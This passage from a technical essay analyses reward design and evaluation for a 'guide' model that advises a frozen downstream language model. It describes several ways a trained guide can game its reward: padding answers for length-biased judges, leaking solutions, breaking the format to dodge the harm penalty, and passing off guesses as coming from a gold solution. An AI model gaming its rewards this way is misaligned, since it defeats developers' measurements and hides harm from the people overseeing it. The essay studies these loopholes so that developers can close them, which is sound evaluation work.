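Suppose advice lowers an answer's true quality from 0.80 to 0.75 but makes it longer, and the judge adds 0.10 for length. The measured score rises to 0.85, so the hinge is zero. Now suppose different advice raises the answer's true quality from 0.80 to 0.85 but makes it shorter, and the judge subtracts 0.10. The measured score falls to 0.75, so the guide is penalized for a loss of 0.05 that never happened. A guide trained against this judge will learn to make answers longer.

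Preferences of this kind remain common in recent judges:

- *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on pairs of answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the verdicts of the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% of those of the MiniMax models. A measure of bias towards padded answers fell from 0.547 for the smallest judge to about 0.13 for MiniMax.
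- *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured style bias between 0.10 and 0.76, and found that the preference for length varies between model families. A correction tuned on one company's judge may therefore not work on another's.
- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models. Judges that gave the same verdict again and again often had a severe preference for one position, and some moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking of judges from one benchmark to another.

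A consistent judge may therefore still be inaccurate. Using several judges helps less than it seems to, because their errors overlap. In *When the Judge Changes*, majority votes were less accurate than they would have been if the judges' errors had been independent.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) warns that making a judge choose between two answers can overstate the evidence that they differ. If the answers are equally good and the judge picks at random, the unguided answer wins half the time, which is twice the highest rate of false harm from a single pair of test results. It is safer to allow ties, show each pair in both orders and count harm only when the two verdicts agree. The developer should also choose a judge from a different model family than the downstream model. Judges tend to favour their own text, a bias that *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026)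 sets out to measure, and an unguided answer is likely to be closer to the downstream model's usual style than a guided one.

Simple mechanical scores can also be exploited. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, trained a guide that labels a user's request as harmful or harmless, explains why, and adds the explanation to the prompt. When the reward counted matching keywords, the guide could label a request harmful, argue that it was harmless and still score well. They replaced the keyword count with a model judge that gives a 1 only if there is exactly one label, the label is right and the explanation agrees with it. This reward still depends on the advice and not on the downstream model's answer, so an accurate warning gets a 1 even if it makes the answer worse.

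### Guides that give away the answer

A guide can also avoid the penalty by writing out the solution for the downstream model to copy, which developers call answer leakage.

How much the guide gains by leaking its answers depends on which model is better at the task. On the mathematics problems that Lingam and colleagues used, the guide alone did slightly better than the downstream model alone, so copying the guide's answers would raise the average score a little. On their KodCode problems, the guide was far weaker, so copying would lower the average, though leaking could still increase the guide's reward on problems that it reliably solves.

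Language models seem inclined to leak solutions even without such an incentive. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), model helpers revealed the full solution in 14.2% of cases, compared with 5.4% for human helpers. Models came close to giving the solution, or greatly narrowed the problem, in another 45.1% of cases, compared with 29.7% for humans.

Lingam and colleagues' judge gives a rating of zero to a strategy that contains the final answer, but the guide keeps the task score, so a leak lowers the reward by at most the weight of the rating. With a format bonus of 0.1 and a top rating worth 0.1, leaking a correct answer earns 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. An honest strategy with a top rating earns at most q + 0.2, where q is its success rate, so leaking earns more whenever the honest strategy would succeed less than 90% of the time. The hinge adds to the incentive to leak because it lowers the reward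 for honest strategies that do harm. An additional penalty for leaks can be large enough to outweigh the task score, so it isn't equivalent to zeroing the rating, although Lingam and colleagues say it is. They don't report how often the finished guide leaked.

One printed strategy for the downstream model includes a claim about what "the gold solution" uses, although the guide had no access to that solution. The guide probably learned the phrase by imitating the stronger model, which did have access. It can therefore present a guess as if it came from the gold solution.

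Hou and colleagues put their safeguards before and after reinforcement learning instead. The copy of GPT-5 that edited hints for the training data rejected any that revealed the answer, sounded certain, added needless reasoning or failed to contrast two possibilities. It required changes to 8.4% of first proposals for one or more of these reasons, and 2.6% of all proposed hints were discarded because they never passed. During reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on right and wrong answers, so only the penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained guide discouraged revealing the answer.

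They then audited the finished guide. They read 100 hints and found none that revealed or implied the answer, though that result alone is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. They also trained small text classifiers to pick the right option without seeing the image or the question. The classifiers were right 25% to 27% of the time when given only the four options, and 22% to 30% of the time when also given the hint. Accuracy with the hint was not significantly better than with the options alone, or than the 25% expected by chance.

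These audits make blatant leakage unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against hints that only narrow the choice. In all three examples printed by Hou and colleagues, the first line of the hint names the right option next to the wrong one the model had chosen, as in "Tractor vs bike". If that were typical, picking one of the two at random would be right half the time. The classifiers found no such pattern. Either the printed examples, which are all successful repairs, are unusual, or the classifiers were too weak to learn the pattern. Hou and colleagues describe the audits as empirical evidence, not as guarantees.

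Removing the benefit of leaking an answer isn't enough to stop it. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained a tutor with a frozen model as its student. After each lesson, the student attempted a variant of the problem with the tutor's words hidden, so a leaked answer was useless. They also applied a fixed penalty to any lesson in which a judge found that the tutor had made a false statement or handed over the solution. The tutor handed over the solution in 61% of lessons without the penalty and 31% with it, while the student's gain was almost the same (0.23 and 0.25). Without the penalty, leaking neither raised nor lowered the reward, so training did not discourage it. The comparison covers one small model and one training run for each version.

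The developer of a guide could use the variant problems to test whether advice leaks the answer, by giving the downstream model the same advice with a version of the problem that has different numbers. A method should help with both versions, while a leaked answer helps only with the original and may mislead the model on the variant. Macina and colleagues built 8,671 such pairs of math problems. They had a model rewrite problems and state the new answers, and kept a variant only if the model got the answer it had stated when it solved the variant from scratch. Questions about photographs would be much harder to vary.

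Whether leaking matters depends on the purpose. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) counts it as leakage when a tutor narrows a problem so far that no key step is left for the student, but notes that the same text is proper in an authorised worked solution. A firm that only wants the right tax liability has no reason to object if an accurate guide supplies it. The firm should object if the downstream model is supposed to be an independent check, or if the firm plans to switch to a stronger downstream model, which would then be copying a weaker model's answers. The rule against leaking also has to allow facts such as this year's tax threshold, which is part of the answer but which a good guide should supply.

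### When a format check makes harm pay less than broken advice

One term of a reward can also cancel another. In Lingam and colleagues' reward, the format check multiplies the whole reward, including the hinge penalty, so malformed advice always earns 0, even when the penalty would otherwise apply. They added the check because, with the task score alone, a guide could leave out the strategy or bury it in other text and still earn a reward whenever the downstream model succeeded.

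Suppose the downstream model always gets a prompt right without advice, the format bonus is 0.1, the judge's rating adds 0.1 and κ = 0.5. Well-formed advice that makes the answer wrong earns 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the guide would earn more by breaking the format.

At this κ, breaking the format earns more reward on average than well-formed advice only when that advice would bring the success rate below 20%. At κ = 2 the threshold is 60%, so a stronger penalty for harm makes breaking the format worthwhile in more cases. GRPO magnifies the difference in reward. If seven of eight pieces of advice earn −0.3 and one malformed piece earns 0, the malformed piece gets an advantage of +2.65, as large as that of the only right answer in a group of eight. This loophole probably did little damage in Lingam and colleagues' experiments, because their guide had already learned the format by imitation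 and GRPO can reinforce only what the guide writes.

The table compares three repairs on the same prompt. The effect of malformed advice depends on whether the code discards it or passes the text on.

| Reward | Well-formed, answer wrong | Malformed, discarded | Malformed, passed on, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty moved outside the format check | −0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
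| Penalty capped at the task score | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Malformed advice earns −κp | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Moving the penalty outside the check works only if the broken text reaches the downstream model and does harm there. The cap closes the loophole, but on this prompt any advice with a success rate between 0 and a third gets the same reward of 0.2, so the reward gives the guide no incentive to improve within that range.

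Giving malformed advice a reward of −κp works in every case, as long as the format bonus is above zero. This treats malformed advice as if it had brought the score down to zero, and gives it no bonuses. The developer can get the same result by leaving malformed advice at 0 and replacing the hinge inside the check with a bonus of κ × min(p, q). That raises every reward for the prompt by κp, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average.

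A fixed penalty for malformed advice, like the one Macina and colleagues use, also works if it is below the worst reward that well-formed advice can earn, but it can shrink the differences in advantage between well-formed pieces of advice. Suppose κ = 2 and the downstream model never solves a prompt alone. Three pieces of advice succeed, four fail and one is malformed. A fixed penalty of −2 reduces the gap in advantage between success and failure from 1.97 to 1.02. With a penalty of −κp, the malformed piece receives 0 because p = 0 on this prompt, so the gap stays at 1.97.

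Macina and colleagues avoid a similar problem with length. They multiply the tutor's reward by a factor that shrinks as its messages and reasoning get longer, but only when the student has improved. If the factor also applied to negative rewards, a tutor with a reward of −0.4 could halve the penalty by writing more.

None of these repairs gives the guide a good option on a prompt where all its advice does harm. If the code discards malformed advice, the user gets the correct unguided answer, but the guide's repaired reward is lower than if its advice had made the answer wrong. Adding an explicit option to give no advice fixes this, because that option earns the full unguided score of 1 on this prompt.

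## Testing whether the trained guide does harm

The penalty applies only during training, so the developer has to test the finished guide on new prompts:

1. Fix everything that affects the unguided score, which means the downstream model's version, its settings, the scorer and the exact prompt it gets without advice.
2. Set aside prompts that played no part in training the guide, choosing κ or choosing which saved version to release.
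3. Run the downstream model on each prompt once with advice and twice without it, mixing the order so that a bad hour at the provider affects all three runs.
4. Compare the guided run with the first unguided run, and report accuracy, repair rate and harm rate.
5. Compare the two unguided runs in the same way.
6. Compute confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts.

Hou and colleagues held back 855 training questions for choosing settings and used the 1,145 test questions only for the final evaluation. A developer who filters unstable prompts out of the training set should still keep them in the test set.

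### Accuracy, repairs and harm

Write B for the accuracy without advice, R for the repair rate and H for the harm rate. Subtracting B from the earlier formula for accuracy with advice gives

change in accuracy = (1 − B) × R − B × H.

For Claude 4.5 Haiku, Hou and colleagues report B = 78.25%, R = 49.40% and H = 6.03%. The formula gives 10.7 − 4.7 = 6.0 points, which matches the measured rise to 84.28%.

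A high repair rate doesn't by itself show that advice improves accuracy. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions mostly about scenes photographed from vehicles, Hou and colleagues also tried having a stronger model criticise Haiku's answers before Haiku answered again. The criticism repaired 49% of the wrong answers but spoiled 32% of the right ones, so accuracy fell from 62.7% to 60.8%. The hints repaired fewer wrong answers (31%) but spoiled only 8% of the right ones, and accuracy rose to 69.1%.

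The confidence intervals come from 2,000 random draws of 1,145 questions from the test set, with repeats allowed. Every result was recalculated for each draw, and the intervals span the middle 95% of the values. Each draw used the same questions for the guided and unguided answers, so differences in difficulty between questions largely cancelled out. Haiku's harm rate has an interval of 4.3% to 7.8%. Its 123 repaired answers and 54 spoiled ones imply an interval of about 3.8 to 8.3 points for the gain in accuracy. Treating the guided and unguided answers as unrelated samples would widen that interval to between 2.8 and 9.2 points.

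### Running the unguided model twice

Suppose the downstream model has a 90% chance of success on every prompt. A second unguided run will get 10% of the first run's right answers wrong, which is a harm rate of 10% without any advice. It will also "repair" 90% of the wrong answers, so accuracy won't change. But a model that always gets the same 90% of prompts right would show no harm on a second run. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two models, so the developer has to measure the harm rate that chance produces.

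Random variation between runs can be large even when the developer has turned sampling randomness off. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents for web development, tests this by accident. It compares agents with and without a simulated user who gives feedback only after a first attempt has failed, so the first attempts should be identical. Yet the first attempt's result changed between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) for one coding model and 104 of 820 (12.7%) for another. If half of these changes are from pass to fail, a model that passes half of its tasks would show a harm rate of about 12% from chance alone.

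The amount of noise also depends on the model. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of 14 models on 294 questions and found that 5.4% of the results changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32. A noise estimate from one model therefore can't be used for another. The paper also warns that two runs give only one estimate of the noise, and that a temporary fault at the provider during one of them would look like ordinary instability.

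Hou and colleagues don't report a second unguided run on their test questions. They ran each model three times on the training questions, but used those runs to build training data. Haiku got at least 71% of the training questions right in all three runs. If its accuracy in a single run was also about 78% on those questions, at most 7% of all questions could have gone from right to wrong between two runs. That would be a harm rate of up to 9%, so chance could in principle account for all of the 6% they measured.

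The closest thing to a control is the instruction to think step by step, which contains no advice about the question. Harm rates were 4.7% with this instruction and 6.0% with the hints for Haiku, 3.0% and 3.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and 5.3% and 4.0% for GPT-5 Nano. The intervals overlap for all three models. Step-by-step reasoning can itself spoil answers, so this comparison doesn't cleanly measure chance, but it suggests that bad hints caused only part of the measured harm.

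Subtracting the harm rate of the second unguided run doesn't give the true amount of harm, because improvements on some prompts make right answers more stable, which offsets losses on others. In the earlier example of two equally common prompts, advice raises the chance of success on A from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers it on B from 0.9 to 0.7. With advice, 16% of all answers go from right to wrong, compared with 17% between two unguided runs. The guide therefore appears to do no harm, even though it lowers the success rate on B by 20 percentage points. To find prompts like B, the developer has to run each prompt many times with and without advice, and allow for the bias that comes from few runs.

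### When less harm isn't better

A guide can do less harm without giving better advice. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in image classifiers, not in language models that read advice. The classifiers first predict concepts from an image, such as the shape and margin of a lesion in a breast ultrasound, then use those concepts to predict a label, such as whether the lesion is malignant. An expert can correct a concept before the classifier predicts the label, and the correction can make that prediction better or worse.

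The correction corresponds to advice, and the uncorrected prediction corresponds to the unguided baseline. But Lai and colleagues trained the model that receives the corrections, while the developer of a guide trains the model that writes the advice.

They score a prediction by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, measured in nats. (An increase of 0.01 nats means that this probability is about 1% lower.) Harm is the average increase in loss after a correction, counting decreases as zero. Useful gain is the average decrease, counting increases as zero. Hence

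loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain.

Harm can fall without any benefit in two ways. The classifier may respond less to every correction, which also reduces the useful gain. Or its uncorrected predictions may get worse, so bad corrections worsen them by a smaller amount.

The clinical experiments used three collections of ultrasound images and two training methods. CorrectiveMean trains on the average loss over the possible sets of corrections, and CorrectiveWorst trains on the highest. Lai and colleagues trained classifiers on every combination of the collections and tested each on all three, which gave 21 comparisons. They gave both classifiers CorrectiveMean's uncorrected predictions so that neither would start from worse ones.

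CorrectiveWorst did less harm in all 21 comparisons, but each time the useful gain fell by more than the harm did. When trained and tested on BUS-BRA, the largest collection, it reduced harm by 0.039 nats and useful gain by 0.073 nats, so the loss after correction rose by 0.034 nats. In a further test, choosing between the two methods by harm alone selected the less helpful classifier on all three collections.

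The 21 comparisons share images and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate studies. The classifiers also predicted the concepts poorly. On a reserved set of 146 cases, the loss rose by 0.008 nats, with an interval that includes zero. The starting predictions also matter, since in one comparison CorrectiveWorst did better when both classifiers started from its own uncorrected predictions.

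The second set of experiments used photographs of 200 bird species and a penalty that, much like the hinge, applies whenever a further correction raises the loss. The penalty lowered harm in all 80 sets of concepts tested and reduced accuracy before correction by only 0.06 points, but the loss was higher before, during and after correction in every set. After Lai and colleagues recalibrated both classifiers' confidence, the classifier trained with the penalty still had a loss about 0.005 nats higher than the one trained without it. Almost all of that difference was present before any correction, so the penalty had lowered harm mainly by making the starting predictions worse.

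To test whether the penalty only weakened the classifier's response to corrections, they fixed the uncorrected predictions and trained only that response. The classifier trained with the penalty did 8.5% as much harm as the one trained without it, and produced 9.3% as much useful gain. They then rescaled both classifiers' responses until the two did equal harm on one set of images, and compared them on another. Average harm, useful gain and loss now differed by less than 0.0005 nats, the margin they had set in advance. On average, the penalty had achieved no more than weakening the response would have. The classifiers still differed on individual cases, with 12% of corrections harmful with one and helpful with the other.

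### Which of these problems a guide can have

Freezing the downstream model rules out the worse start, unless the developer compares two guides using different unguided baselines.

A guide can lower its harm by writing bland advice that changes few answers, and the hinge penalty somewhat favors such advice. We don't know how much useful gain a guide would lose this way, because the figures for image classifiers don't measure the size of the effect in language models.

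The matched-harm comparison needs a different method because written advice can't be weakened by multiplying it by one tenth. A developer can take a guide trained without the penalty and use its advice on a random share of prompts. Using it on a quarter of prompts cuts both the harm and the useful gain to a quarter. A penalised guide should produce more useful gain for the same amount of harm.

The running example, in which assertive advice raises scores on hard prompts and lowers them on easy ones, shows how this works:

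| | Useful gain | Harm | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive advice on every prompt | 0.08 | 0.04 | +0.04 |
| Assertive advice on a random quarter | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| Gentle advice on every prompt | 0.02 | 0 | +0.02 |

Gentle advice passes because it does no harm, while assertive advice diluted to the same useful gain does 0.01. A penalised guide with a gain of 0.02 and a harm of 0.01 would fail, although its harm is 75% lower than that of assertive advice. The test needs no new calls to the downstream model. For prompts where the diluted guide gives no advice, the developer uses the answers from the second unguided run, so that chance affects both sides of the comparison.

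Hou and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this test for reinforcement learning as a whole. After imitation, their guide repaired 125 of Haiku's answers and spoiled 72. After reinforcement learning, it repaired 123 and spoiled 54. Using the earlier guide on a random three quarters of questions would also have spoiled about 54 answers, but repaired only about 94. Allowing for chance changes would make the earlier guide look even worse. For the other two models, reinforcement learning increased repairs and reduced harm. Reinforcement learning therefore did not just make the guide change fewer answers.

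It also helps to report how often the guide stays silent, how long its advice is, and how often the downstream model's final answer changes when it gets advice. The last figure should be compared with how often the answer differs between two unguided runs. A guide that changes few answers beyond that baseline is too cautious to have much effect, whatever its harm rate.

### Harm in one group of prompts

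An overall harm rate can hide a group of users who bear most of the harm. With Hou and colleagues' hints, Haiku's harm rate was 1.2% on Visual7W, a set of general questions about photographs, and 16.0% on VCR, which uses film stills. Each test had 5,000 questions, and about nine in ten of the answers that the hints spoiled were on VCR.

Groups can also differ in useful gain while harm looks the same, so a test that measures only harm can miss the difference. Lai and colleagues divided their ultrasound cases by how many concepts the classifier had predicted correctly. On BUS-BRA, CorrectiveWorst reduced harm by 0.035 to 0.043 nats in every group. But the loss after correction rose by 0.141 nats in the group with the worst concept predictions, compared with 0.024 in the middle group and no clear change in the best group.

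The developer should choose how to group prompts, for example by subject, language, length or difficulty, before seeing the results. Grouping by difficulty can make harmless advice look harmful. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering each prompt correctly, and the developer labels a prompt easy if the model got it right in the unguided run. Advice with no effect will then seem to lower accuracy on easy prompts from 100% to 50%. To avoid this, the developer can sort prompts using one set of unguided runs, then compare the guided runs with a fresh set of unguided runs.

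Detecting harm in a small group of prompts takes repeated runs. Assertive advice lowers the score on easy prompts from 0.90 to 0.85. If each prompt is run once with advice and once without, it takes about 330 easy prompts before a typical measured drop clearly differs from zero. With eight runs each way, it takes about 42, provided the prompts are alike. Testing many groups also produces false alarms, in roughly one group in 20 at the usual 5% level if the guide does no harm. The developer should check any group that looks harmed on new prompts before changing the guide.

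### Harm after the downstream model changes

A test result, like a stored baseline, applies only to the downstream model that produced it. A developer who replaces that model needs to repeat both unguided runs.

For the five models that Hou and colleagues' guide had never trained with, their percentages imply these counts and approximate 95% intervals:

| Downstream model | Accuracy without hints | Repaired | Spoiled | Change in accuracy, points |
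|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 91.0% | 39 | 32 | +0.6 (−0.8 to 2.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.9% | 26 | 24 | +0.2 (−1.0 to 1.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.2% | 34 | 24 | +0.9 (−0.4 to 2.2) |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 85.3% | 73 | 47 | +2.3 (0.4 to 4.1) |
| Nova Pro | 83.8% | 81 | 67 | +1.2 (−0.9 to 3.3) |

Only Grok's gain is clearly above zero.

Hou and colleagues argue that gains are smaller for stronger models because those models have fewer errors to repair, not because the hints are less effective at repairing them. Across 17 combinations of model and question set, they found that higher unguided accuracy was associated with smaller gains (a correlation of −0.60) but not with a lower repair rate.

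That can't be the whole explanation for the unfamiliar models, because Grok and Nova Pro start from about the same accuracy as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5 Nano, which the guide trained with. The hints repaired 203 answers and spoiled 72 for the two familiar models combined, compared with 154 repaired and 114 spoiled for Grok and Nova Pro. Two models in each group are too few to be sure, but the results suggest that some of the guide's skill, including its skill at avoiding harm, is specific to the models it trained with.

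After changing the model, the developer should also check on which prompts the advice now does harm, since these may differ even if the harm rate doesn't. Hou and colleagues don't report how much the prompts harmed before and after such a change overlap.

### The missing experiment

None of these tests can show whether the penalty itself reduces harm. That requires training several guides that differ only in κ, for example at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Each should start from the same imitation-trained guide and use the same prompts, judge, format rule and number of calls. The training code has to average several guided runs for each piece of advice and skip dividing by the group's standard deviation, because otherwise κ may cancel out. It should also scale the rewards to the same overall spread at every κ, so that a higher κ doesn't move the guide further from its starting point.

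Each κ needs several training runs with different random seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a language model trained repeatedly with the same data and settings but different seeds. The variation between those runs was roughly twice the sampling variation that researchers usually report. In one of Lai and colleagues' clinical comparisons, the change in loss ranged from −0.007 to +0.025 nats across six seeds. Two guides, one trained at κ = 0 and the other at κ = 1, could easily differ that much for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

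Lai and colleagues' bird experiment is a useful model for the design. They trained classifiers with penalty weights of 0, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, using three seeds and ten sets of concepts. Weights of 1 and 3 achieved 10% and 28% of the harm reduction seen at 100, without detectably increasing the loss measured after some of the corrections. That loss rose at weights of 10 and above.

They also trained classifiers with a cruder method that shrinks the weights linking concepts to species, tuned to do about the same harm. The penalty gave a lower loss than shrinkage at penalty weights up to 30 and a higher loss at 100, though the match was imperfect because shrinkage did slightly less harm on the test images at some penalty weights. A moderate penalty may therefore be worth using even if a strong one isn't, and an experiment with only one positive κ might not show this.

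Two extra comparisons would help explain any effect of the penalty on a guide. The first applies the guide with κ = 0 to only a random share of prompts, to test whether timid advice explains the effect. The second trains a guide without the hinge but multiplies each prompt's reward by 1 + κp. Like the penalty, this gives extra weight to prompts the downstream model usually gets right, but it has no bend at q = p. If this guide does as well as the penalised one, the bend isn't needed.

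The developer should choose κ on validation prompts, then run the full test once. The penalty works if, at some positive κ, the guide does less harm than the diluted κ = 0 guide with the same useful gain, and the difference in harm is larger than the variation between seeds.

The test is affordable. In the earlier cost example, with eight guided runs for each piece of advice and a stored baseline, training one guide takes 257,600 calls. Almost all of those are guided runs, so the guide with κ = 0 uses nearly the same compute as the others. Testing six values of κ with three seeds each requires 18 training runs and about 4.6 million calls. These would cost roughly $2,100 at the average price Hou and colleagues paid for unguided answers from their three small models. Their reinforcement learning took about nine hours on one H200 graphics processor, so 18 training runs of that length would take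 about a week.
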